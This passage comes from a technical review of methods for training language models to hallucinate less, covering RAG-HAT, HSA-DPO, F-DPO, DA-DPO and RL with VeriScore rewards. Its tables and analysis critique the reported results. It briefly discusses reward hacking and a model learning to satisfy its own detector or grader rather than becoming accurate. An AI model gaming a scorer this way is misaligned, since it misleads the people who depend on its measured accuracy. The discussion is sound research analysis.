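The FactTune-FS baseline comes from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, who did test a trained model with a run-time correction added. Their training method has no rewriter. The model writes several answers to each prompt, FActScore rates them, and DPO trains the model to prefer the higher-rated answer in each pair. (A second version, FactTune-MC, needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers, and uses the share that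 agree as a measure of confidence.)

The run-time correction was DoLa, a decoding method with no detector. It compares the next-word predictions from a model's later and earlier layers, and favours words that gain probability in the later ones. Tian and colleagues tested the combination on biographies of 59 people and on questions about 50 medical conditions, none of which were in the training data. The table gives the percentage of facts that were correct or, for the medical questions, both correct and relevant.

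| Model and task | Neither | DoLa only | FactTune-FS only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, biographies | 56.8 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| Llama 1 7B, medical | 63.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | 70.1 | 69.6 | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, medical | 63.5 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 79.4 |

These figures are from the November 2023 version. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) revised the headline reductions in error rate, relative to Llama 2 Chat, for the conference version, from 58% to 53% for biographies and from 40% to 50% for medical questions, so some of the figures above may have changed too.

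Adding DoLa to the trained model beat the better single method in three of four cases by percentage, but the counts are less favourable. In the Llama 1 biographies, it removed 1.75 wrong facts per biography, but also 2.37 correct ones. On the Llama 2 medical questions, the counts hardly changed. Only the Llama 1 medical answers had clearly fewer wrong facts and clearly more correct ones. The Llama 2 biographies had more wrong facts and fewer correct ones than with the trained model alone.

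DoLa's effect without training was also a poor guide to its effect after training. It lowered Llama 1's medical score by 5.4 points before training but raised it by 6.0 afterwards. Its effect also varies between models. *DoLa* (2023) reports gains of 2% to 4% on FACTOR, where a model must pick the one true continuation of a passage from four options. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) retested DoLa and found a similar gain for Llama 3.1 8B, from 63.9% to 67.4%, but a loss for the original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, from 72.1% to 70.4%.

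FActScore both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so the model might have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check the Llama 1 biographies against Wikipedia. By their count, training raised accuracy from 58.2% to 84.6%, a gain about as large as the one FActScore measured. The human check did not include the combination with DoLa.

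None of these percentages can be compared with EVER's. Llama 2 7B Chat, with no factuality training, scored 74.8 on Tian and colleagues' biographies and 36.8 on Kang and colleagues', probably because Tian and colleagues used well-known figures, while the 183 subjects include many obscure ones. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer.

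## RAG-HAT: from a written description of the error to a preference pair

Each of EVER's training pairs consists of two biographies. A year later NewsBreak, a local-news company, built a system whose paired answers are much more alike, because the chosen answer is normally an edited copy of the rejected one. *RAG-HAT* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a detector explains each error, a rewriter uses the explanation to edit the answer, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The name stands for hallucination-aware tuning in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program finds relevant documents and puts them in the model's prompt. NewsBreak wanted to use RAG to answer questions about restaurants, crime reports and community events, so the system targets faithfulness.

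### RAGTruth, the source of the labels

The detector learned from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that an overlapping NewsBreak team had already published. It has prompts of three kinds, 2,965 in total: everyday questions with three web passages each, restaurant and nightlife listings to turn into a written overview, and news articles to summarise. Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, responded to every prompt, producing 17,790 answers. Paid annotators marked each phrase that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. They found at least one such phrase in 43% of all answers and in 69% of the overviews.

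In one example, the question is how to prepare for an ultrasound. The passage recommends 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy for good 3D pictures, and 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones. The model's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures, and the annotators marked that phrase as an evident conflict.

The annotators applied a strict standard of faithfulness, counting even a true fact as a hallucination if the documents don't contain it. They gave such cases an extra tag so that researchers can exclude them. Two annotators labelled each answer independently and agreed on 91.8% of answers, but only 78.8% of phrases. *CORTEX* (2026) still describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG benchmark with human labels precise enough to test detectors token by token.

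The annotators also missed many hallucinations. In *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model compared its own judgements with the original labels on the test answers, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 disagreements. The corrected labels show 1.68 times as many answers with a hallucination and 3.1 times as many hallucinated phrases. One news article reported that 100 people were ill, of whom 95 were passengers and five were crew. A model summarised this as 100 passengers and five crew, and the original annotators didn't mark the error. The training labels probably have similar gaps, so a detector trained on them will learn to miss some errors.

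### A detector in two parts

RAG-HAT's detector checks an answer one sentence at a time, producing a label (hallucination or not) and a written explanation for each. RAGTruth had human labels but lacked detailed explanations, so Song and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write them. GPT-4 Turbo analysed each sentence and gave its own verdict. If the verdict disagreed with the human label, it tried again, up to a fixed number of attempts. This filter removes explanations that reach the wrong conclusion, but those that remain may still reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning.

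GPT-4 Turbo also wrote what the team calls *defensive advice*, which points out anything in the sentence that a strict reader might challenge. In one case, a model described a restaurant's Honey Avocado Ale as popular among customers based on one reviewer's recommendation. GPT-4 Turbo warned that the source doesn't really support this claim, though many people would accept it.

The obvious design is one model that writes the explanation and then the label. It did clearly worse than a model trained to output the label alone, as these sentence-level results on the RAGTruth test set show:

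| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, explanation then label | 49.4 | 72.0 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, explanation then label | 67.6 | 64.1 | 65.8 |
| The same, with extra DPO training on correct and incorrect verdicts | 72.1 | 65.0 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, label only | 76.0 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

Song and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the explanation dilutes the training signal. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises errors on every token of the target text. If the explanation is 99 tokens long and the label is one, the label makes up 1% of the target, and the model can lower its loss mainly by imitating GPT-4 Turbo's prose. Putting the explanation before the label may matter too, since a misreading in the explanation can lead the model to the wrong label, much as in snowballing.

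Joint training can work if the model has a separate output for the label. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, attach a small detection head to a language model and train the two together. They report better token-level detection and fewer hallucinations in the model's own answers. Explanations also slightly worsened the performance of FaithRS's trained detector, whereas HalluClean's written reasoning helped general-purpose models not trained in detection. Perhaps reasoning before giving a label mainly helps models that haven't learned the task.

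The NewsBreak team therefore split the job between two Llama-3-8B models. The first outputs only the label, and the second receives that label and writes the explanation and the advice. The second model doesn't check the label, so when the first flags a true sentence, the second has to explain an error that doesn't exist.

On whole answers, the detector's precision was 87.3% and its recall 80.8%. Its F1 was 83.9, compared with 78.7 for the Llama-2-13B detector that Niu and colleagues had trained and 76.7 for GPT-4 Turbo. The published comparison exaggerates the gain on question answering, 74.8 against 58.2, because 58.2 is the older detector's score for locating phrases. Its score for whole answers was 68.2. The new detector caught 90% of the faulty business overviews but only 60% of the faulty summaries.

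### Rewriting and rechecking

When the detector flags an answer, GPT-4 Turbo receives the original prompt with its documents, the answer and the explanations. It is told to correct the reported errors with as few changes as possible. For the ultrasound answer, the explanation might be that the passage gives 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures, so only the two numbers would need to change. GPT-4 Turbo is also allowed to return the answer unchanged if it finds nothing to fix, which gives some protection against false flags.

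Answers without a flag also go to GPT-4 Turbo, but with the defensive advice. GPT-4 Turbo is allowed to tighten existing sentences but not to add sentences or information. The claim about the ale might become "one reviewer highly recommends the Honey Avocado Ale". A pair made this way teaches the model to claim no more than the source does, even where the original answer contained no clear error. However, some unflagged answers contain errors that the detector missed, and those errors may remain in the chosen version.

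The detector then checks the rewritten answer. If it finds a hallucination, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the answer again. This keeps GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes out of the training data as long as the detector can find them.

In their conference slides, Song and colleagues give a practical reason for preferring DPO to a separate reward model. The RAGTruth annotators often struggled to agree on which of two hallucinations was more severe, which makes it hard to rank answers. Pairing an answer with its repaired copy avoids that judgement.

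The whole process runs without human annotators, so the team could extend it to new prompts, using web questions from the MS MARCO dataset and BBC articles from XSum. The final training set had 19,721 pairs:

| Source of the answers | Repair pairs | Deleted-sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth prompts, answers by GPT and Llama models | 9,275 | 2,832 |
| RAGTruth prompts, new answers by Qwen | 1,590 | 465 |
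| MS MARCO questions | 2,465 | 740 |
| XSum news articles | 1,840 | 514 |

NewsBreak chose to train Qwen1.5-4B-Chat because it is small and fast. Song and colleagues wanted the rejected answers to reflect Qwen's own output, so they had it write new answers. But about 61% of the pairs still began as answers from other models. A pair built from a GPT-4 mistake, for example, may train Qwen to avoid a sentence it would rarely have written anyway.

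Training took one pass through the data with the DPO constant β set to 0.8, which the team describes as relatively high. In the earlier worked example, a margin of 5 gave a loss of 0.47 with β at 0.1. With β at 0.8, the same margin gives a loss of about 0.02, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from the pair.

### Pairs that reject a missing sentence

Models trained only on the repairs began to write less. This may be because baseless additions outnumber contradictions in RAGTruth, and the simplest way to repair a baseless statement is to delete it. If the chosen answers are often shorter, DPO can teach the model to be brief as well as accurate.

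A model can also seem more faithful than it is because its answers are short. Niu and colleagues found that longer answers generally contained more hallucinated phrases, and that in question answering and summarisation these phrases were more common towards the end of the answer.

RAG-HAT corrects this with a second kind of pair, called *overly cautious penalization*. A program takes a chosen answer, deletes one sentence at random and labels the shortened copy as rejected. In the bridge example, the chosen answer might be "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. It carries trains across the Firth of Forth." The rejected answer would be just the first sentence, which is also true.

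Since the text before the deletion cancels out of the DPO margin, training on this pair raises the probability of continuing to the second sentence relative to stopping. If the deleted sentence comes from the middle of an answer, training favors writing it over skipping ahead. The documents should usually support the deleted sentence, because the full answer has passed the detector. The 4,551 deleted-sentence pairs therefore discourage the model from leaving out supported detail, while the repair pairs discourage it from adding unsupported detail.

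Song and colleagues tested these additions on 1,000 questions from WebGLM, a dataset for answering questions from web pages, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The full system won 51.5% of comparisons against a version trained without defensive advice, and 54.1% against a version trained with neither the advice nor the deleted-sentence pairs. They attribute the 2.6-point difference to the deleted-sentence pairs.

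The evidence is weak. With 1,000 questions, a win rate of 51.5% could easily be chance, and no version had the advice without the deleted-sentence pairs. The pairs seem to have helped overall quality a little, but their effect on length is unknown because the paper gives no answer lengths or claim counts for any version.

### Three scorers, three reductions

The team measured the hallucination rate, the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination, in three ways. The table also includes the run-time baseline, in which the detector checks the untrained model's answer and, if it finds an error, has the model write a new answer only once.

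| Test set and scorer | Untrained Qwen | Untrained, detect and regenerate once | Trained with RAG-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, the system's own detector | 36.9 | – | 22.7 |
| RAGTruth, GPT-4 Turbo | 51.3 | 44.2 | 41.3 |
| RAGTruth, human annotators | 34.4 | – | 25.7 |
| WebGLM, the system's own detector | 21.3 | – | 12.0 |
| WebGLM, GPT-4 Turbo | 46.7 | 38.8 | 37.9 |

The system's own detector measured an improvement of 14.2 points on RAGTruth, GPT-4 Turbo measured 10.0, and the human annotators measured 8.7. The human count, which is the most convincing, fell from about 155 faulty answers out of 450 before training to about 116 afterwards, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

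The detector's count was 2.5 points above the human one before training and 3.0 points below it afterwards. Qwen may have learned to avoid the errors the detector recognises more than the ones it misses, since every chosen answer had to pass that detector. Gaps of this size could also be sampling error in a test of 450 answers. Either way, the fall measured by the detector was about 60% larger than the one people found, which is a reason for caution about systems scored only by their own detector.

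GPT-4 Turbo gave the highest rates, partly because it raises more false alarms. In the detection test, people had found no hallucination in 30% of the answers it flagged. But people also miss errors, as the re-annotation of RAGTruth showed. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators were only about 77% accurate after two rounds of training, and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. The true rates for Qwen may therefore be higher than the human figures. If the annotators overlooked the same share of faulty answers before and after Qwen's training, the proportional reduction of about 25% still holds. If they overlooked mostly subtle errors while Qwen's training removed mostly obvious ones, the true reduction is smaller.

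*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to get closer to human judgement. Its method, FaithJudge, shows the judge model several other answers to the same prompt, with their human annotations, before it grades a new one. This raised the judge's F1 from 76.9 to 83.4 on RAGTruth's question-answering prompts and from 77.1 to 86.3 on its business overviews. FaithJudge needs prompts that people have already annotated, which RAGTruth supplies.

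The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B on a mixture of summaries and RAGTruth tasks. These rates aren't directly comparable with RAG-HAT's figures, but they suggest that Qwen1.5-4B-Chat had much more room for improvement than a strong current model. Song and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try the method on larger models.

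### Answer quality

The team also tested whether people and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers. The figures below are win rates, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Test set and judge | Untrained Qwen | Trained with RAG-HAT |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, GPT-4 Turbo | 41.1% | 57.3% |
| RAGTruth, human annotators | 33.2% | 40.8% |
| WebGLM, GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5% | 58.5% |

The trained model leads on RAGTruth by 16 points when GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers and by 8 points when people do. The human judges called about a quarter of the comparisons ties. Part of the difference between the two leads may arise because GPT-4 Turbo also rewrote the answers that Qwen learned to prefer.

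Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias in *Preference Leakage*. They trained pairs of small models, the students, on data from two different large models, then had both large models judge which student answered better. Their score measures how far the win rate each judge gives its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as judges, the score was 23.6% when the students learned to imitate the judge's answers. It was 5.2% when they learned through DPO from the judge's choices between two given responses. RAG-HAT falls between these cases because it uses DPO, but the chosen answers are largely GPT-4 Turbo's own edits.

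The judging instructions also don't directly reward an answer for including more useful information. They define the better answer as the one that reflects the details of the prompt more accurately and follows its guidelines more closely, so a shorter answer could win. The win rates are good evidence that training did no obvious damage, but they don't show whether the answers became less informative.

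### Training compared with a second attempt

By GPT-4 Turbo's count, training beat detect-and-regenerate by 2.9 points on RAGTruth and 0.9 points on WebGLM. That is a difference of 13 answers out of 450 on the first test and 9 out of 1,000 on the second, small enough to be chance or a slight preference of GPT-4 Turbo for text like its own. Nobody scored the regenerated answers by hand. (The paper's column of averages seems to show a much larger lead, 29.9% against 44.2% on RAGTruth, but the first figure averages three scorers and the second comes from GPT-4 Turbo alone.)

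The baseline was also fairly weak, since it discards the detector's explanation and accepts the second attempt without checking it. Niu and colleagues had already tried a slightly stronger method, using their older detector to choose between answers from two models with similar hallucination rates. For Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, picking the answer with fewer flagged phrases lowered the rate from 52.4% to 41.1%, by the human labels. That 22% reduction is close to the 25% that RAG-HAT's training achieved by human count, though on different models. When they accepted only answers with no flagged phrases, the rate was 19.3%, but only 328 of the 450 prompts had such an answer, and those were probably the easier ones.

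GPT-4 Turbo, RAG-HAT's own rewriter, would have been an even stronger run-time baseline. It could have repaired Qwen's flagged answers before the user saw them, as in Microsoft's service, but Song and colleagues used it only to prepare training data. They also didn't train a model on rewrites that GPT-4 Turbo made without the detector's findings, so RAG-HAT's results don't show how much Qwen gained from the explanations and how much from imitating a far stronger model. In the EVER experiments, most of the gain from training came from pairs made without a detector.

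Training has a clearer advantage in everyday operation. The trained model writes each answer once and can stream it to the user immediately. Regeneration interferes with streaming and, at the rate the detector flagged answers on RAGTruth, would mean writing about 37% of them twice. NewsBreak considered streaming essential for its products, so it would have had reason to favour training even if the two methods were equally accurate.

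The NewsBreak team didn't test the trained model while also regenerating the answers that the detector flagged. By GPT-4 Turbo's count, 51.3% of answers on RAGTruth were faulty with neither training nor regeneration, 44.2% with regeneration alone and 41.3% with training alone. If regeneration removed the same proportion of faulty answers from the trained model as from the untrained one, the combined figure would be about 36%. The real gain could well be smaller, because the errors left after training may be the ones that this detector tends to miss, and because its precision falls as hallucinations become rarer. The detector had already flagged 102 of the trained model's 450 answers, so the team only needed to have the model regenerate those to run the experiment.

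## HSA-DPO and F-DPO: putting the detector's labels into the training loss

RAG-HAT's detector explains each error in words, but only the rewriter uses the explanation. The resulting preference pair doesn't record how serious the error was or guarantee that the chosen answer is true. HSA-DPO adds a severity score to the DPO loss, and F-DPO adds a label that marks each answer as factual or hallucinated.

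### A severity score for each sentence

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces HSA-DPO (hallucination severity-aware DPO) for models that describe images and answer questions about them. GPT-4 and GPT-4V first label a small set of answers, sentence by sentence. For image descriptions, GPT-4 also gets written annotations of the objects in the picture. The labels give each faulty sentence an error type (object, attribute or relationship), a reason and a severity score. Correct sentences score 0, errors in minor details 1, noticeable errors that leave the scene understandable 2, and errors that change the viewer's understanding of the scene 3.

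Xiao and colleagues (2024 preprint) then train an open model, InternVL-Chat-Plus-v1.2, to produce the same labels. A second open model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, rewrites each faulty answer using the detector's findings. The original and the rewrite form a preference pair. Making 16,000 pairs this way cost $600, compared with $1,600 for GPT-4V and $4,800 for human annotators.

On the team's hand-labelled test set, the detector had 87.8% precision and 88.8% recall. Its accuracy fell to 74.3% when it also had to name the type of error. The detector also scores severity, which is the only one of these labels that enters the loss. The test set includes human severity scores, but the main results don't show how well the detector's scores match them.

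### The severity-weighted loss

For each pair, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,q(y_w) - S\,q(y_l)\,]\big)$$

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} s_j$$

Here $q(y_w)$ and $q(y_l)$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, as in plain DPO. $s_j$ is the severity of sentence $j$ in the rejected answer, and $T$ is the number of sentences. The only change from plain DPO is the factor $S$, so setting $S$ to 1 gives plain DPO.

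Suppose a model describes a street in five sentences. One version gets the colour of a parked car wrong, which scores 1, so $S$ is 1/5, or 0.2. Another adds a skateboarder who isn't there, which scores 3, so $S$ is 3/5, or 0.6. The table shows the size of the loss gradient with respect to each answer's log-ratio at the start of training, with β at 0.1.

| Rejected answer | $S$ | Push to raise the chosen answer | Push to lower the rejected answer |
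|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong colour, five sentences | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Invented skateboarder, five sentences | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Either one, plain DPO | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Invented skateboarder, one sentence | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The severe error gets three times the weight of the mild one, as intended. But in a five-sentence answer, both get less weight than in plain DPO. If all the errors are severe, $S$ exceeds 1 only when they appear in more than a third of the sentences. For a long description with one mistake, the severity-aware loss therefore weakens the penalty, though less so when the mistake is severe.

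As a side effect, the factor changes the likelihood of the text the answers share before they first differ. With $S$ at 0.6, 40% of that text's log-ratio remains in the margin instead of cancelling out, so training also makes these mostly true sentences more likely. With $S$ at 3, training makes them less likely.

A factor below 1 also gives different losses to the two earlier cases, which had the same loss under plain DPO even though the chosen answer had become more likely in one and less likely in the other. With $S$ at 0.6, the loss is 0.52 where the chosen answer became more likely and 0.57 where it became less likely. Some of HSA-DPO's advantage may come from this added incentive to keep the chosen answer likely, rather than from ranking errors by severity. Training with the same value of $S$ for every pair would test that, but the published ablation has no such run.

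In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address the problem of true sentences in rejected answers more directly. They argue that preferences over whole answers add noise because hallucinated answers also contain true content, so they use sentence-level factuality labels as a mask in the loss.

### How much severity weighting adds

Xiao and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on two image description benchmarks. The first two columns of results give the percentage of answers with a hallucination. Coverage is the percentage of objects in the picture that the model mentions.

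| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Object HalBench | AMBER | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Pairs rewritten without the detector | 42.1 | 32.4 | 52.1 |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0 | 27.3 | 53.6 |
| Detector's pairs, plain DPO | 6.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 |
| Detector's pairs, severity-weighted | 5.3 | 13.4 | 47.3 |

(The abstract gives reductions of 76.3% and 36.1%, but these results imply 89% and 63%.)

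Severity weighting accounts for 1.4 points of the 41-point fall on Object HalBench and 2.1 points of the 23-point fall on AMBER. On Qwen-VL-Chat, it lowered the rate from 14.3% to 11.0% on Object HalBench and from 19.7% to 19.0% on AMBER. Severity weighting did better in all four comparisons, but the differences are small and have no reported margin of error.

The detector matters far more. When LLaVA rewrote the answers without the detector's findings, training on the pairs barely helped. The RAG-HAT experiments lack this comparison. In EVER, by contrast, pairs made without a detector produced most of the gain, probably because the chosen answers came from retrieved documents that already held the right facts, whereas LLaVA, a fairly weak model, had to find the errors by itself.

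Coverage fell by 3.7 points, so the trained model makes fewer errors partly by mentioning less. Nearly all of that drop occurred under plain DPO. Xiao and colleagues also found little improvement in errors about actions and relationships, which were scarce in the training pairs.

In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues used the same loss but defined severity differently. They show the model its own faulty sentence and ask whether it contains a hallucination. The sentence scores 0.5 if the model recognises the error, 1 if it does so only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still doesn't. The score rises further for an invented object or for several types of error in one sentence. The score therefore mainly measures how hard the error is for the model to recognise, not how badly it misleads the reader. The gain over plain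 DPO was again small. On a captioning test, the share of answers containing hallucinations fell from 5.6% with plain DPO to 4.5%, compared with 47.3% for the untrained model.

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, report results for HSA-DPO close to the original ones, with LLaVA-1.5-13B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench falling from 44.6% to 5.0%. Two newer methods that choose between answers the model wrote itself did slightly better, at 3.3% and 2.6%. Nam and Jeong argue that rewriting makes the preference pairs less useful for training because it produces text the model would be unlikely to write.

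### Flipping a pair when the preferred answer is false

HSA-DPO assumes that the rewrite is better than the original. That assumption may not hold for ordinary preference data, since annotators can prefer a confident falsehood. F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO), which Chaduvula and colleagues proposed in January 2026, handles this with one binary label per answer, $h = 0$ for factual and $h = 1$ for hallucinated.

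The method first computes $\Delta h = h_l - h_w$, the rejected answer's label minus the chosen one's. If the result is −1, the chosen answer is false and the rejected one true, so the program swaps them. Training then uses the ordinary DPO margin $m$ with a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big]$$

After the swap, $\Delta h$ is 1 when only the chosen answer is factual. When the labels match, $\Delta h$ is 0 and the loss is plain DPO. Chaduvula and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100.

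Take the earlier pair in which annotators prefer Sydney to Canberra as the capital of Australia. At the start of training $m$ is 0. With β at 0.1, the possible treatments compare as follows:

| Treatment | Chosen answer | Value inside the sigmoid | Loss | Push, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Sydney | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Margin without flipping | Sydney | +10 | 0.00005 | Almost none |
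| Flipping without the margin | Canberra | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Both | Canberra | −10 | 10.0 | Almost 100% |

The second row shows why the margin helps even without flipping. When a pair's chosen answer is false, the formula makes the loss so low that the pair has almost no effect on training. Flipping the pair makes it useful for training.

With both changes, the initial push only doubles, but it lasts much longer. When $m$ reaches 50, the push is below 1% of its maximum under plain DPO but still about 99% under F-DPO, so the model keeps learning from these pairs.

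That persistence makes label errors harmful. Suppose the labeller is wrong about 10% of answers, independently. Of the pairs with one true and one false answer, 81% get the right labels, 18% get matching labels, which reduces the loss to plain DPO, and 1% get reversed labels. But when both answers are true, 18% of pairs wrongly get different labels, and the margin then pushes the model away from a true answer. Real errors also aren't independent. A labeller that treats Sydney as the capital of Australia will mark "Sydney" true and "Canberra" false, which reverses the pair and gives it the full margin.

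GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the data, was prompted to mark vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated, as well as false ones. A bare "Canberra" might therefore be labelled hallucinated for being incomplete. Both answers would then have the label 1, so the original preference for Sydney would stand. In 10,000 of the 45,000 training pairs, both answers are labelled hallucinated.

### Results on seven models

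The team built its pairs from an existing preference dataset and added false answers that a language model made by inserting errors into correct ones. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4o-mini on held-out prompts. Chaduvula and colleagues tested the two changes separately on five of the models.

| Model | Untrained | Plain DPO | Flipping only | Margin only | F-DPO |
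|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | – | – | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | – | – | 11.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

F-DPO beat plain DPO on every model, though Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than before training. The margin helped more than flipping in four of the five models. The margin-only results for Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B are identical on all three published measures, which looks like a copying error.

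Results were much weaker on AlpacaEval, an outside set of 805 prompts, where GPT-4o-mini again graded the answers. After training, the hallucination rate fell in four models and rose in three. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, although it had improved the most on the held-out prompts. Its helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10, and its share of inadequate answers rose from 4% to 6%. The other six models' helpfulness scores stayed level or rose slightly.

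On the team's own held-out prompts, Qwen3-8B's helpfulness instead rose from 4.76 to 7.07. GPT-4o-mini rated 49% of the untrained model's answers to those prompts inadequate, against 4% on AlpacaEval. This gap suggests that the prompts suited the untrained model badly, and that training raised its score partly by teaching it the kind of answer they call for.

TruthfulQA provides better outside evidence for Qwen2.5-14B because GPT-4o-mini doesn't grade it. On multiple-choice questions with one correct option each, F-DPO raised the model's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while plain DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

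### The cost to general ability

Preference training can also damage skills unrelated to the errors in the pairs. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured this damage on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from weakened images or deliberately inserted errors. They attribute it to easy pairs, where the two answers differ so obviously that the model overfits to crude differences.

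DA-DPO (difficulty-aware DPO) estimates difficulty with two existing models. CLIP scores how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA supplies the probability of each answer. A pair is hard when the gap between the chosen and rejected answers is small on these measures. The method combines the two gaps into a multiplier for β between 1 and 2, with the hardest pairs near 1. An easy pair therefore affects training more at first, but its effect fades sooner. With the paper's β = 0.2, a pair with a multiplier of 2 has less effect than a pair with a multiplier of 1 once their margins pass about 4.4.

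The first two result columns below are hallucination rates. GQA and SEED-Bench measure general accuracy on questions about images.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER | Object HalBench | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| Plain DPO, β = 0.1 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Plain DPO, β = 0.2 | 30.0 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| Plain DPO, β = 0.4 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
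| DA-DPO, β = 0.2 | 28.0 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

The paper's main comparison uses plain DPO with β at 0.1. At that setting, plain DPO lowers GQA accuracy by almost 17 points, and DA-DPO recovers 14.5 of them. Much of that recovery comes from the higher β alone. DA-DPO's multiplier gives it an effective β between 0.2 and 0.4, and plain DPO with β at 0.2 or 0.4 scores within 1.3 points of DA-DPO on GQA. DA-DPO's advantage on SEED-Bench is more convincing, since it beats plain DPO at both settings by more than nine points. Deleting the easiest half of the pairs worked less well, scoring 56.3% on GQA and 52.2% on SEED-Bench.

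A large loss of general ability isn't inevitable. Nam and Jeong found that HSA-DPO changed LLaVA-1.5-13B's scores on three general image benchmarks by less than two points each, with two rising and one falling.

A pair can look hard because its label is wrong, but DA-DPO assumes that the difference between its answers is subtle. On these 180,000 pairs, a CLIP model scored the chosen answer higher in 77% of cases, and LLaVA did so in 64%. When either model scores the rejected answer higher, DA-DPO treats the pair as harder and lets it influence training for longer, even if the label is wrong. Qiu and colleagues also trained plain DPO separately on each quarter of the data. Training on the hardest quarter didn't reduce hallucinations the most, which they attribute to noisy pairs, including some whose "rejected" answer was correct.

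*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives less weight to ambiguous or nearly identical pairs. This offers some protection against bad labels, but it could also discount careful repairs. If two responses differ only in that one says 1882 and the other 1890, the pair would get less weight even though that difference is what the model should learn.

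## Using the scorer as the reward: Meta's factual reasoning model and TruthRL

HSA-DPO and F-DPO change how much each preference pair counts, but developers still collect all the pairs before training starts. As the model changes, it stops making some of the errors in those pairs and may start making others that the pairs don't cover. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a scorer's grade for each answer is the reward. The scorer replaces the detector, and there is no rewriter. The main risk is reward hacking, where the model raises its score without becoming more accurate or useful.

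Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Meta, applied this method to long factual answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first posted in August 2025 and revised in July 2026. On six sets of factual prompts, DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before it answers, had a factual precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without that training. The team suspected that this was because reinforcement learning for reasoning models mostly rewards correct maths and code. They tested whether rewarding factuality would teach a model to reason in ways that make its answers more accurate.

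### How VeriScore checks an answer

Most of the reward comes from VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed to score finished answers. It has three steps, shown here on the sentence "The Forth Bridge opened in 1882 and carries trains across the Firth of Forth."

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with a few neighbouring sentences for context, and extracts the verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state. This sentence contains two, the opening date and the trains. The model skips opinions, advice and fiction.
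2. VeriScore sends each claim to Google as a search query and collects the titles and snippets of up to ten results.
3. Another model reads the claim with its search results and labels it supported or unsupported. Here the trains should pass and the date should fail, so the factual precision is 50%.

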